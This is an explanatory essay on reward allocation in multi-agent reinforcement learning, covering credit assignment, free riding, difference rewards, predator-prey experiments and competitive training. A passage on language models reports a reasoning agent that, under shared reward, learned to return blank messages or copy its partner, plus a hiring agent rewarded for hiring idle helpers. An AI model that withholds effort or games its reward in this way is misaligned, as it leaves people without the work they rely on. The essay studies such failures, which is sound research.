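Unclear credit can make an agent lazy. If it stands still while a teammate earns a shared reward, its learning algorithm may reinforce standing still. A less skilled agent may also get in a skilled teammate's way while it explores. The group's reward then falls, and the less skilled agent learns to stay out of the way before it has learned to help.

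Such accidents average out over enough episodes, but this can take many. In policy-gradient learning, a common family of methods, an agent picks actions partly at random, then makes them more likely if the return was high and less likely if it was low. To learn that one action is better than another, it has to detect the difference in return between them.

Suppose a robot can turn left or right, and turning right adds δ = 1 to the group's total. Each robot's contribution also varies for other reasons, with a standard deviation of σ = 2, independently of the other robots. Under full payment to each, the robot's return is the sum of n contributions, so its variance is nσ². If the robot tries each direction k times and compares the averages, the standard error of the difference is √(2nσ²/k). For the true difference to be twice the standard error, the robot needs

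k = 8nσ²/δ² = 32n

tries in each direction. A lone robot needs 32, a robot in a team of ten needs 320, and one in a team of a hundred needs 3,200.

Rescaling the reward doesn't help. An equal split divides both the robot's effect on its return and the standard error by n, so k stays the same. With individual reward, the robot would need only 32 tries in a team of any size, as long as its own environment reward included the whole benefit of turning right. That condition fails in Cleanup, where most of the benefit of a clean river goes to other agents.

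The calculation assumes that the other robots' contributions vary independently. If they rise and fall together, for example because a blocked aisle delays them all, the variance can grow with n² instead of n. But an agent can reduce the variance by subtracting the part of the return it can predict.

The noise isn't always a serious obstacle in practice. *Avalon-M1* notes that in studies from 2020 and 2022, training agents on the team reward alone with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, worked as well as using methods designed for credit assignment.

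### Balch's foraging robots

*Reward and Diversity in Multirobot Foraging* (Balch, 1999) compared individual and shared reward in a task where a robot lost nothing by working. Teams of one to eight simulated robots collected red and blue objects and delivered them to the area of the matching colour. Each robot had six ready-made behaviours, such as wandering, fetching the nearest red object or taking it to the red area. It used Q-learning to choose which behaviour to activate based on nine yes-or-no facts about its situation.

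Under local reward, only the robot that delivered an object received the reward. Under global reward, every robot received the full reward whenever any robot made a delivery. Balch's third scheme, shaped reward, was also individual, but it rewarded intermediate steps such as picking up an object and carrying it in the right direction.

Teams learned the task under local, shaped and global reward. Teams trained with local or shaped reward performed nearly identically and were statistically indistinguishable from the best hand-coded team, though those with shaped reward reached that level faster. Teams trained with global reward performed worst.

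Unclear credit is the better explanation for this result. Under global reward, a robot that was wandering aimlessly when a teammate made a delivery received the same reward as the teammate. Free riding can't explain the result, because a robot lost nothing by working and received the full reward for its own deliveries.

Balch also measured how much the robots in a team differed. He grouped robots with similar policies and calculated the team's social entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the fraction of the team in each group. Eight identical robots score 0, two groups of four score 1, and eight different robots score 3. Teams with a global reward were the most diverse, and teams with a shaped reward were usually the least diverse. Across the experiments, the more diverse teams tended to perform worse.

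Balch attributes the uniformity under local reward to the fact that robots rewarded for their own actions tend to receive the same reinforcement in the same situation. Under global reward, what a robot learns also depends partly on what its teammates were doing at the time. All the robots started with random policies, and some of their differences may remain because the global reward was too vague to remove them. The diversity under global reward is therefore not good evidence of a clever division of labour.

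### A few teammates help, many do not

Shared reward can also make credit clearer, at least in small teams. *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams* (Radke, Larson and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates this in a small game with four locations. One location gives a reward, but only after some agent has visited a second location, which works like a switch and gives no reward itself. The other two do nothing. The agents can't see whether the switch is on.

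A lone agent did not learn the value of visiting the switch and earned only 25.2% of a perfect agent's reward. Two agents with an equal split earned 66.5% of their optimum, which is about the best possible result given that roughly a third of all moves were random by design. They did better because of the timing of the reward. An agent that is at the switch when its teammate collects receives half the reward immediately, so it learns that going to the switch is worthwhile.

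Larger teams brought diminishing returns. Their agents estimated more similar values for different actions and visited the switch more often than necessary. The pattern was similar in Cleanup and in Neural MMO, a game in which agents forage for food and water, where results peaked at two to four agents per team and then declined. In Cleanup, the two cleaners in a team of four divided the river between them, but two of the three cleaners in a team of six mostly worked on the same stretch.

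Part of the decline may come from crowding rather than unclear credit. In these experiments, the whole population was one team, so a bigger team also meant more agents in the same environment, and the researchers measured reward per agent. Six agents around one orchard may each get fewer apples than a smaller team would, even if they learn perfectly. The 2022 experiment avoided this problem because it always had six agents and changed only how they shared reward.

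Radke and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that an agent's equal share carries less information about what any agent did as the team grows, because the share approaches the average reward per agent and hardly varies from one moment to the next. But multiplying the reward by n would restore the variation without making anyone's contribution easier to detect. Contributions are hard to detect because each agent's own effect is small relative to everything else in the sum, as in the robot calculation above.

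Smaller teams are one way to limit the noise, and an own-weight between individual reward and an equal split is another.

### Difference rewards

A difference reward pays each agent the amount by which its presence raises the group's total G:

D_i = G(all agents) − G(all but i)

Suppose three robots, A, B and C, can photograph three sites worth 10, 6 and 4 to the group. Extra photographs of the same site add nothing. A is at the site worth 10, while B and C are both at the site worth 6. C then moves to the empty site worth 4.

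| | Before C moves | After C moves |
|---|---|---|
| Group total | 16 | 20 |
| C's reward if each robot earns the value of its site | 6 | 4 |
| C's reward under full payment to each | 16 | 20 |
| C's difference reward | 16 − 16 = 0 | 20 − 16 = 4 |

If each robot earned the value of its own site, C would lose 2 by making a move that gains the group 4. Under the difference reward, any move C makes changes its reward by the same amount as the group's total, because the second term, the total without C, does not depend on what C does.

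Giving C all of G as its reward produces the same gain but adds noise. If bad light cuts the value of A's photograph from 10 to 3, G falls by 7, while C's difference reward stays the same because both of its terms fall by 7. A difference reward also prevents free riding if G includes the costs. In the earlier example, the worker would receive 6 − 2 = 4, regardless of group size.

Difference rewards need not add up to the group's total. Before C moves, A receives 10 and the others receive nothing, a sum of 10, while the group earns 16. After the move, the robots receive 10, 6 and 4, which happen to add up to the group's 20.

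The second term is hard to calculate. According to *Local Approximation of Difference Evaluation Functions* (Colby, Duchow-Pressley and colleagues, 2016), calculating it requires the state of the whole system, every agent's action and the formula for G. The designer must also decide what "without agent i" means, for example removing the agent or giving it a fixed default action. This can be hard to decide in a long task, because the other agents might have acted differently if agent i had been absent.

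Agents can approximate difference rewards even if they know only their own situation, their own action and the current value of G. Each agent learns to estimate G from its own situation and action, then subtracts from the current G its estimate of what G would have been had it taken a default action. This method beat learning from G alone on two test problems, one in which agents choose which night to visit a bar that is less pleasant when crowded, and one in which rovers observe scattered points of interest. It achieved up to 98% of the performance of exact difference rewards. It can't remove all the noise, though, because an agent that doesn't know what the others just did can only subtract the effect of what they usually do.

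*Speaking the Language of Teamwork* (2025) replaces the formula with rankings from a language model. In one of its tasks, two agents have to reach two different switches. An agent may learn to wait to see which switch its teammate heads for, and training can end with one agent contributing nothing. The language model ranks situations from each agent's point of view, assuming that the teammate will do its part, and the method builds an individual reward from the rankings. The designer no longer needs a formula for G but has to trust the language model to rank situations correctly.

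### When it pays for agents to differ

Balch found the opposite in robot soccer, where more diverse teams did better. He suggests this is because soccer needs a team, whereas a single robot can forage on its own.

We can answer more precisely by looking at how the group's total depends on individual effort. Suppose two agents each split one unit of effort between two tasks, and the group's total is the sum of the two task scores.

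| A task's score is | Total if both agents split their effort evenly | Total if each takes a different task |
|---|---|---|
| The highest effort by any one agent | 1 | 2 |
| The sum of the agents' efforts | 2 | 2 |
| The lowest effort by any one agent | 1 | 0 |

Specialists do better when concentrating the same amount of effort in fewer agents raises a task's score, and worse when it lowers the score. The result also depends on how the task scores are combined. If only the better score counted, taking different tasks would bring no advantage in any row. Under the sum rule, it would be better for both agents to work on the same task.

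In foraging, an object counts the same whoever delivers it, but robots also get in each other's way. The first fact alone would seem to put foraging in the middle row, where diversity is unnecessary, in line with Balch's results. Kaminka and Douchan (2025), in *Heterogeneous foraging swarms can be better*, trained foraging robots to choose how to respond to an imminent collision. Under an earlier reward, each robot gained by spending less of its own time on collisions, even at the swarm's expense. Kaminka and Douchan derived a new reward from the difference-reward formula, using estimates each robot can make from the timing of its own collisions. In general, swarms did best when their members learned to respond differently.

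This doesn't contradict Balch, whose robots all had the same built-in way of avoiding collisions and only learned which job to do next. Two robots that meet in a narrow aisle do better if only one gives way, even if they are equally good at collecting objects.

### Language models that share one reward

In at least one recent experiment with language models, an agent stopped contributing. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined ReMA, a method that trains two agents to solve math problems together. One agent plans and checks progress, and the other carries out the reasoning. They take turns, and every turn receives the same credit for the final answer.

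To measure an agent's influence, the researchers blocked the model's access to one of that agent's messages and recorded how much the predictions for the next message changed. Before training, both agents had substantial influence. During training, the reasoning agent's influence rose slightly and then fell towards zero. The agent often returned a blank message or repeated what the planner had written. Accuracy on the MATH500 problem set fell from 75.0% to 74.4%.

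No agent was individually penalised for writing, so this wasn't free riding in the sense used here. Zhang and colleagues trace much of the behaviour to the learning algorithm, which divides the update from each conversation by its number of turns. If a two-turn conversation and a six-turn one both end in the right answer, each turn in the shorter one gets three times the weight. Conversations with a lazy partner tended to be shorter, so training favoured them.

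Removing the division helped but did not solve the problem. The researchers therefore also gave credit for influential messages and trained the reasoning agent to discard its earlier work and start again when that helped. With all three changes, average accuracy over seven benchmarks rose from 52.0% to 58.4% for a model with 7 billion parameters. A single agent trained on the same kind of reward scored 55.1%, which was better than the original two-agent team. Some of the seven tests are small, and the restarts improved results by themselves, so not all of the gain comes from getting the lazy agent to work.

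*Stronger-MAS* (2025) adds an individual reward for each agent's role to the team's reward. For example, when one agent writes a program and another writes tests for it, the team reward is the share of a trusted set of tests that the program passes, and each agent also earns a reward for its own part. The individual rewards give a clearer signal, but the designer has to specify what counts as good work in every role.

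*Avalon-M1* trains its agents using only a shared team reward. One agent acts as chief executive and can hire up to eight specialists. Over 200 training steps, the average score on 16 benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8%, so a shared reward can support useful learning with as many as nine agents.

Two features of the method may help. Each update averages out noise over a large batch of attempts. The agents also share a network, so one attempt can provide several examples of a similar decision. If the agents face interchangeable situations, these extra examples can cancel the noise that adding agents creates. Robots that each learn a separate policy don't have this advantage.

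The higher scores don't show that every specialist contributed. When *Avalon-M1* compared the team with a single agent allowed to write as much text as the team, the single agent recovered about four fifths of the team's advantage. Training also penalised the chief executive for hiring fewer specialists than the budget allowed, which gave it a reason to hire specialists even when they had no useful work to do.

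## Hunting experiments that disagree about sharing

Group hunting is a useful test of reward sharing because a hunt can require both effort and a division of roles. A predator that blocks an escape route may help its partner make the catch without touching the prey. If only the predator that makes the catch is rewarded, the one that blocks may receive nothing. If all the predators receive a share, blocking is rewarded as much as chasing, but a predator that rests also gets the same reward.

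Biologists have long debated whether animals such as chimpanzees hunt together because they share the meat. Field observations can show that sharing and group hunting occur together, but not that one causes the other. In a simulation, researchers can set the rewards, and two teams that did so reached opposite conclusions. *Collaborative hunting in artificial agents with deep reinforcement learning* (Tsutsui, Tanaka and colleagues, 2024) found that sharing helped predators learn complementary roles. *Sharing is Not Needed* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2021), a workshop paper, found that predators hunted worse the more evenly they shared.

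### Chasers and blockers

Tsutsui and colleagues put one to three predators and one prey in a square arena, where the predators had 30 seconds to touch the prey. Ten times a second, each agent chose to accelerate in one of 12 directions or do nothing. A predator received +1 for a capture and −1 for leaving the arena, with no penalty for moving. Each agent learned independently with its own deep Q-network, as in the Pong experiment.

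The predators' acceleration was 120%, 100% or 80% of the prey's. Under individual reward, only the predator that made the catch received the +1, while under shared reward all the predators received a reward. Sharing doesn't apply to a lone predator, so there were 15 conditions. The researchers trained each condition with ten random seeds and tested each seed on 100 hunts.

Predators at least as fast as the prey didn't need each other, since even a lone one succeeded in 99% of hunts. A lone slow predator rarely succeeded, and each additional predator raised the success rate. (Tsutsui and colleagues plot the success rates of the slow predators but do not print the figures.)

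More predators would catch more prey even if they ignored each other. If a lone predator succeeds with probability p, then n independent predators all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.1, that gives 0.19 for two predators and 0.27 for three. Two slow predators did much better than this kind of prediction with shared reward, but not with individual reward.

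To see how the predators hunted, the researchers divided the arena into 1,600 cells and counted how often each agent was in each cell. They correlated each predator's counts with the prey's. A predator that chases the prey everywhere gets a correlation near 1.

| Slow predators | Individual reward | Shared reward |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.95 | – |
| Two | 0.83, 0.78 | 0.65, 0.01 |
| Three | 0.41, 0.56, 0.45 | 0.17, 0.54, 0.03 |

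When the two predators were rewarded individually, both chased the prey. Under shared reward, one chased while the other spent most of its time in a few places, which the researchers interpret as blocking or ambushing.

A low correlation alone doesn't establish this, because a lazy predator that stayed in one corner would also have a map unlike the prey's. The distances the predators travelled don't establish it either, although they differed between partners under shared reward and not under individual reward. The success rate is better evidence, because a pair with one idle member should have caught about as much as a lone predator, but the pair caught far more than two independent predators.

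Supplementary data for *Collaborative hunting in artificial agents with deep reinforcement learning* also show that in pairs with shared reward, the chaser made the catch more often than the blocker. Blocking would therefore have earned less reward under individual reward, which may be why individually rewarded pairs didn't learn it. In groups of three with shared reward, however, blockers made more of the catches.

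The researchers also hand-coded a pair of predators with rules for chasing, taking shortcuts and ambushing. This pair succeeded in 74.4% of hunts against prey trained in the shared condition, so a fixed division of roles can work well without any learning. When ten people controlled the prey with a joystick, success again rose with the number of predators, which suggests that the learned predators were not just exploiting a weakness in the prey they trained with.

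### Three predators did as well without sharing

With three predators, sharing no longer gave an advantage, as individually rewarded predators succeeded about as often as those that shared. They also succeeded more often than predicted for independent hunters. The correlations show that sharing still changed how the predators hunted, but dividing roles did not visibly improve their success.

One of the journal's reviewers questioned how the study could describe predators with no shared reward as cooperating. In their reply, Tsutsui and colleagues accepted that this was a more limited form of cooperation. They compared it to that of groupers and moray eels, which hunt together but don't divide the catch. They also suggested that the small arena contributed, because a predator could use the boundary and the other predators' movements to cut off the prey.

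This explanation seems plausible, because three predators approaching from different sides leave few exits even if none of them is trying to block one. But it limits the main result considerably. Sharing clearly improved success in only one of the conditions Tsutsui and colleagues tested, the one with two slow predators.

### Predators that stopped moving

Zhao and colleagues used a similar game, with two obstacles in the arena and a prey that also learned. Each predator received a penalty for moving, equal to a × F, where F is the force it exerted and a is a number that the researchers varied. Predators did not share this penalty under any allocation scheme.

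When a predator collided with the prey, it had a 20% chance of killing it. A kill produced a fixed prize, which the predators divided according to their distance from it. Predator i's share was proportional to

(d_i + 1 − k)^(−s)

where d_i is its distance from the kill, k is the smallest possible distance between two agents and s is a "selfish index". The researchers used seven values of s, from 0 to 10,000. Suppose that three predators are at the minimum distance, 1 unit beyond it and 3 units beyond it.

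| Selfish index s | Nearest predator | Middle predator | Farthest predator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (equal split) | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 57% | 29% | 14% |
| 2 | 76% | 19% | 5% |
| 10,000 (in effect, individual reward) | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The prize is the same size in every row, so only its division changes.

Training lasted 60,000 episodes of 75 steps. The researchers counted kills per episode, with prey picked at random from all those trained. With individual reward, kills increased steadily as the group grew. With an equal split, kills stayed the same or fell. In groups of six, each increase in the selfish index increased kills.

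Costs had the clearest effect. At a = 0.01, predators that split reward equally barely moved and caught nothing, whereas those with individual reward still caught many prey at the highest cost tested. The free-riding inequality predicts this difference. Predators made fewer kills under every scheme when prey were faster, and individual reward still did best.

The result for group size is harder to interpret because Zhao and colleagues averaged over the different action costs and prey speeds when showing how group size interacted with sharing. The poor results of large sharing groups may therefore come mainly from the runs with high action costs. Separate results for six predators with an equal split and no action cost would be useful.

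### Counting kills favours individual reward

The number of kills isn't quite the right measure either, because it leaves out the effort predators put into hunting. Individual reward can lead to more hunting than is good for the group. Suppose a kill is worth 10 and six predators are equally good hunters. Five of them hunting together make 1 kill per episode on average, and adding the sixth raises this to 1.14.

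| | Value of hunting per episode |
|---|---|
| To the group, if the sixth predator joins in | 1.4 |
| To the sixth predator, under an equal split | 0.23 |
| To the sixth predator, under individual reward | 1.9 |

Under individual reward, the sixth predator makes 0.19 kills per episode, some of which the others would have made without it. If it receives a penalty of 1 per episode for hunting, the group gains when it hunts, but it hunts only under individual reward. If the penalty is 1.6, it still hunts under individual reward, although the group loses 0.2.

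Counting kills therefore favors individual reward somewhat, but this probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Predators that barely move catch nothing, and an individually rewarded predator that kept losing more reward than it gained would have a reason to stop.

### Does good hunting survive a switch to sharing?

Zhao and colleagues also took predators that had learned to hunt with individual reward and trained them for another 60,000 episodes, keeping some on individual reward and switching others to shared reward. Those that switched got worse, both at a = 0.02 and when moving carried no penalty. The researchers conclude that successful coordination is not a Nash equilibrium under shared reward.

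That conclusion is reasonable when predators are penalized for moving, but it doesn't follow when they aren't. A predator that receives a fixed fraction of every prize can't gain by making its group catch less, so the drop without a movement penalty can't be free riding. All the predators were also learning at once, so the experiment did not test whether one of them could gain by switching alone. The drop without a penalty looks like a failure of learning, perhaps because it was unclear which predator's actions had earned the reward.

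The finding is also uncertain. The team's longer 2022 version, *Sharing Rewards Undermines Coordinated Hunting*, does not report a drop when moving was free. If that drop occurred, sharing has a further disadvantage unrelated to movement costs. Otherwise, free riding could explain the whole effect.

### Wolfpack: a reward for being there

A third option is to reward only the predators near the capture. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) uses this rule in a game called Wolfpack, in which two wolves chase a prey on a grid. When either wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a set distance, called the capture radius, receives a reward. A wolf alone inside the radius receives r_lone. If both are inside, each receives a larger reward, r_team, on the reasoning that two wolves can better protect the carcass from scavengers.

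With r_lone = 1 and r_team = 2, a lone capture yields 1 in total and a joint capture yields 4, so the rule increases the total reward as well as dividing it. A wolf that stays away gets nothing, but a wolf can let its partner chase the prey and still be rewarded if it arrives in time for the capture.

The wolves made more joint captures when the radius was larger and when r_team was higher relative to r_lone. They learned either to meet first and then hunt together, or to have one wolf find the prey and wait for its partner before catching it.

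Waiting is worthwhile only if the bonus outweighs the delay. With r_lone = 1, r_team = 1.5 and the usual discount factor of 0.99 per step, a wolf that considers only the current prey should wait up to 40 steps, since 0.99⁴⁰ × 1.5 is just above 1. By this reasoning, wolves that discount the future less should wait longer and hunt together more, but Leibo and colleagues found the opposite. They offer an explanation for a similar result in their apple-gathering game, but not for Wolfpack. One possibility is that a patient wolf also cares about the later prey it could catch instead of waiting.

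Larger neural networks led to more joint captures. Leibo and colleagues point out that hunting alone is easier to learn, because a lone hunter can ignore where its partner is. Two wolves with the same incentives may therefore behave differently because one has a larger network.

Leibo and colleagues did not compare their rule with individual reward or an equal split, so Wolfpack doesn't show whether sharing helps. It does suggest a drawback of rewarding proximity. A blocker guarding a distant exit may make the catch possible but miss the reward because it is outside the radius. The intermediate values of s in Zhao and colleagues' formula have the same problem, because they reward following the chase more than guarding an exit that the prey then avoids.

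### How the designs differ

| | Tsutsui and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues | Leibo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for a capture | To the catcher alone or to every predator; amount under sharing unclear | Fixed prize, divided by distance from the kill | To each wolf within the radius; more if both are there |
| Cost of moving | None | Private, from zero upwards | None described |
| Number of predators | 1 to 3 | Varied, including 6 | 2 |
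| Prey speed | Varied | Varied | Not varied |
| Learning algorithm | Independent deep Q-networks | MADDPG | Independent deep Q-networks |
| Measure | Share of hunts that succeed | Kills per episode | Wolves per capture |

Multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient (MADDPG) gives each agent its own policy and evaluator. The policy uses only what the agent observes. During training, the evaluator also takes in the other agents' observations and predictions of their actions.

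Tsutsui and colleagues state in their methods section that all predators "were rewarded" for a capture, but not how much each one received, so it is unclear whether they split the reward equally or gave each predator the full amount. Nagoya University's press release about the study, *Cooperative hunting requires less brainpower than previously thought* (2024), describes the prey as "divided among the group", which suggests a split. If each predator received the full amount, sharing would have doubled the total reward for a pair and tripled it for a group of three.

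In that experiment, the distinction probably matters little. Moving carried no penalty, so under either rule a predator gained nothing by leaving the work to others. But the penalty for leaving the arena is larger relative to a reward of 0.5 than to a reward of 1, which could make predators more cautious near the edge. The distinction matters a great deal in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, because giving each of six predators the full reward would have made its reward for a kill six times as large while leaving its penalty for moving unchanged.

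### What could explain the disagreement

The most likely explanation is the movement penalty that each agent bears alone. Zhao and colleagues describe coordination through shared reward as a special case that arises when actions carry no penalty, which is the case Tsutsui and colleagues studied. On this reading, both results can be right, because sharing makes it worthwhile to block for a partner, but also to rest if the penalty for running is high.

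Group size may also matter. In the experiment by Tsutsui and colleagues, sharing helped two slow predators but didn't affect the success of three. If individually rewarded predators surround the prey more easily as their number grows, sharing would help less in a group of six, while its disadvantages would remain. But two group sizes are too few to establish a trend, especially when the larger groups come from another game.

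Prey speed explains less of the disagreement. Tsutsui and colleagues found that sharing helped only when the prey was faster, but Zhao and colleagues also varied prey speed, and individual reward did best at every speed.

The experiments also differ, less obviously, in what counts as a catch. Tsutsui and colleagues' predators needed only one touch, so a blocker that intercepted the prey once could end the hunt. Zhao and colleagues' predators needed five collisions per kill on average. Prey that survives a collision may escape again, which probably makes a persistent chase more valuable and an ambush less so.

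The effect of the learning algorithm is hard to predict. Each evaluator in MADDPG uses the other agents' actions, which should make credit assignment easier and so help predators that share rewards. MADDPG is therefore a poor explanation for why those predators did worse. But an algorithm can prevent cooperation even when the incentives favour it. Weng and Lee (2026) report in *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation In Shared-policy Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* that ordinary exploration caused cooperation to collapse in games where full cooperation was stable and gave the highest payoff. Their agents all used one deep Q-network, unlike the predators here, so the same failure may not occur in hunting.

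### An experiment to decide it

The most informative test would keep the movement penalty the same and change only who receives it. Six slow predators would divide a fixed reward equally. In one version, each would be penalized for its own movement, as in Zhao and colleagues' study. In the other, the six would split every movement penalty equally. The researchers would compare both versions with a third group given individual rewards, measuring kills minus total movement penalties.

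Pooling the costs is better than removing them, because the group still bears the same cost for running, so the best way to hunt doesn't change. Pooling removes only the incentive to leave the running to others. If the predators with pooled costs then did as well as those with individual reward, free riding would explain why sharing failed. If they still did worse, the problem would be in learning. Repeating the test with two predators, and with both learning algorithms, would connect it to the result of Tsutsui and colleagues.

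Pooled costs would also add some noise, because every predator's reward would change whenever any of the six moved. If some predators still stood idle, giving one of them a hard-working policy, as in the test described earlier, would show whether they had failed to learn.

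## What agents learn when the winner takes all

Under winner-takes-all reward, the agent that ranks or arrives first receives the whole prize, and a close second receives nothing. This is harsher than one version of Zhao and colleagues' experiment, in which the nearest predator received the whole prize for each kill. There, a predator that won two prizes kept them even if a rival won three.

When agents compete to collect items, one more item always increases an agent's individual or relative reward, but it changes who gets a fixed prize only if it changes who is ahead. Some contests award prizes by rank, such as 5 for first place, 3 for second and 1 for third. Winner-takes-all is the extreme case, where first place gets everything.

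Only the order of the results matters, so a policy's average yield no longer determines whether learning reinforces it. A policy that usually does badly can be the better choice if it sometimes comes first.

### Ten agents and one prize

Ten agents each choose between a safe policy, which always yields 5, and a risky one, which yields 10 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. The risky policy yields 2 on average, so an agent that switches to it from the safe one lowers its own expected reward by 3. The switch also lowers the group's expected total and the agent's expected reward relative to its rivals by the same amount. The safe policy is therefore better under individual, shared and relative reward.

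Now suppose the agent with the highest yield wins a fixed prize, with ties broken at random. If all ten agents stay safe, each wins with probability 0.1. An agent that gambles alone wins whenever its gamble succeeds, which happens with probability 0.2. Gambling lowers its average yield from 5 to 2 but doubles its chance of winning, so its learning algorithm reinforces the gamble.

The chances change as more agents gamble. If m of an agent's nine rivals gamble, a safe agent can win only when all m gambles fail, and it then has the same chance as the other safe agents. It wins with probability

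0.8^m / (10 − m)

If the agent gambles as well, there are m + 1 gamblers. At least one of them succeeds with probability 1 − 0.8^(m+1), and each is equally likely to take the prize. As long as one safe agent remains, a gambler therefore wins with probability

(1 − 0.8^(m+1)) / (m + 1)

| Rivals that gamble | Chance of winning with the safe policy | Chance of winning with the risky policy |
|---|---|---|
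| 0 | 10% | 20% |
| 4 | 6.8% | 13.4% |
| 8 | 8.4% | 9.6% |
| 9 | 13.4% | 10% |

An agent does better by gambling unless all nine of its rivals already do. Nine risky agents and one safe agent therefore form a Nash equilibrium. If one of the gamblers switched to the safe policy, its chance of winning would fall from 9.6% to 8.4%, and if the safe agent gambled, its chance would fall from 13.4% to 10%. The expected total is 9 × 2 + 5 = 23, compared with 50 if everyone stays safe.

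Whether this is a failure depends on what the designer needs. If the ten yields add up, as with items in a warehouse, the group has lost more than half its output. But if the agents are proposing designs and the designer will use only the best one, the gambling helps. With ten safe agents, the best result is always 5. The best mix of the two policies is nine gamblers and one safe agent, which gives a best result of 10 with probability 0.87 and 5 otherwise, or 9.3 on average.

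A designer who wants the larger total can offer more prizes. With k equal prizes, an agent in an all-safe group wins one with probability k/10, while a lone gambler still wins with probability 0.2. Gambling therefore doesn't change the agent's chance of winning when there are two prizes, and lowers it when there are three or more.

### When the prize is everything the group collects

The prize above was fixed. If the winner instead takes everything the ten agents collect, each agent does better by gambling, regardless of what the others do. A lone gambler wins 55 with probability 0.2, so it earns 11 on average, while staying safe would earn it 5. All ten agents end up gambling, and the expected total falls to 20.

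But a pooled prize also gives a likely winner a reason to help its rivals, since it will collect their earnings. Goodman (2018), in *Learning multiagent coordination in the absence of communication channels*, found this in a tournament of repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Every player met every other player, and the highest scorer received the sum of all the scores. The learning agent faced five fixed strategies, including tit-for-tat, which copies its opponent's last move, and one that always defected.

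The agent found a winning strategy within 500 training episodes. At first it was hostile, cooperating with tit-for-tat just enough to stay ahead. Over 20,000 episodes, it learned to cooperate more and occasionally gave in to the constant defector, which made the prize bigger.

Goodman also trained pairs of agents that shared the prize if either of them won. One partner learned to defect most of the time and win, while the other cooperated with it and sacrificed its own score. They had no separate way to communicate, so they recognised each other by their opening moves. These strategies were fragile because a team that is already winning gains by letting its rivals score more. This shrinks its lead, so a small change in policy could turn a win into a loss.

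The opponents in this tournament never learned. Opponents that did learn might have stopped accepting help that was just enough to keep them in second place.

### Opponents that keep improving

The best argument for competition is that the task gets harder as the agents improve, so the designer doesn't have to build a series of harder environments. This works when an agent trains against opponents about as good as it is, because it learns little from one that always beats it or always loses to it.

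Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2018), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, tested this idea with four-legged and humanlike simulated bodies. Pairs of agents competed in one of four contests: racing to opposite goals, getting past an opponent or blocking it, wrestling in a ring, and taking or defending penalty kicks. The winner generally received +1,000 and the loser −1,000.

This reward is close to winner-takes-all, because adding 1,000 to each result would give the winner 2,000 and the loser nothing. The two differ slightly because, as in Pong, discounting gives an agent a reason to delay a negative reward but not a reward of zero.

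Bansal and colleagues began with a shaping reward, which they call the exploration reward, paid at every step for basic skills such as standing and moving towards the goal. They combined it with the contest result as follows:

training reward = w × exploration reward + (1 − w) × contest result

Agents received the reward for winning or losing only at the last step of each contest. The weight on the exploration reward, w, fell steadily to zero over the first 500 training iterations, or 1,000 for penalty kicks, which was 10–15% of a typical training run. After that, the agents learned only from winning and losing.

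The agents learned skills that no part of the reward specified. Blockers raised a hand to stop their opponents, who learned to duck under it. Wrestlers knocked each other over with their heads, and one learned to step aside at the edge of the ring when its opponent charged. Before kicking, penalty takers moved quickly left and right to mislead the defender.

To check whether the exploration reward had produced these skills, the researchers trained other agents with that reward throughout. Agents that were later rewarded only for the contest result clearly beat them. Wrestlers that kept the exploration reward learned little more than to stand and move to the centre of the ring. A kicker trained this way learned to carry the ball towards the goal, but a good defender easily stopped it.

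### Choosing whom to train against

Competition did not automatically provide opponents of the right strength. When each agent always trained against the other's latest version, one pulled ahead early and the other never recovered. Bansal and colleagues had more success when they drew opponents at random from older versions. They then compared wrestlers trained against different ranges of past opponents by having them fight each other.

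| Opponents during training | Human-shaped wrestler's win rate | Four-legged wrestler's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Latest version only | 25% | 34% |
| Latest fifth of past versions | 40% | 36% |
| Latest half of past versions | 63% | 36% |
| All past versions | 35% | 50% |

The researchers suggest that results differ between the two bodies because an untrained human-shaped agent falls over in a few steps and so is a useless opponent, while an untrained four-legged one is still hard to push out of a small ring. Human-shaped wrestlers also did better when they trained in a pool of three policies, because an agent that always meets the same opponent can learn tricks that work only against it.

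Some of the skill carried over to a task without an opponent. In a simulated wind, a trained wrestler stayed upright and in the ring for an average of 372 steps under the weakest force, compared with 179 for an agent trained alone to walk. The averages were 123 and 95 under the strongest force. This is weaker evidence that competition helped than it seems, because the wrestler's early training rewarded it for standing near the centre, whereas the other agent had practised moving forwards. An agent trained alone to stand still in a ring would have been a better comparison.

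The experiment also didn't compare ways of allocating reward, so it shows that competing against opponents that learn can produce skill, but not that a single prize is the best way to reward agents. The effect requires rivals that can interfere with each other. In the ten-agent example, no agent's policy affects another's yield, so competition encourages gambling without making anyone more skilful.

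### Two traders that both lost

Competition can make agents worse at their task when the task, unlike wrestling, isn't only about winning. In *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Liquidation Strategy Analysis*, Bao and Liu (2019) trained two agents that each had to sell 500,000 shares of the same stock within 60 days. Large sales push the price down, so an agent usually does better by spreading them out. Bao and Liu measured success by implementation shortfall, which is the cost of trading, including the money lost because the agents' own sales lower the price.

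Bao and Liu compared three reward rules. Under the first, each agent received its own reward. Under the second, a joint rule, each agent received half the sum of the two rewards, according to their formula, although they write that the rule gives each agent the full sum. Under the third, a competitive rule, the agent with the higher reward kept it, and the other received its own reward minus the winner's. For example, rewards of 6 and 2 would become 6 and −4.

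Like pure winner-takes-all reward, the competitive rule can greatly reduce what an agent receives for falling slightly behind. With rewards of 6 and 5.9, the agent that is 0.1 behind receives −0.1 instead of 5.9. The two rules differ because, under the competitive rule, the winner doesn't take the loser's share and the loser's result still depends on the margin.

Joint reward gave about the same shortfall as individual reward. Under the competitive rule, the pair's total shortfall roughly doubled, and each agent did worse than it had under individual reward. After 1,500 episodes under this rule, both agents were still selling well and had similar costs. Within about another 500, one had learned to outperform the other, and the total cost rose sharply. By the end of training, one agent was selling all its shares on the first day.

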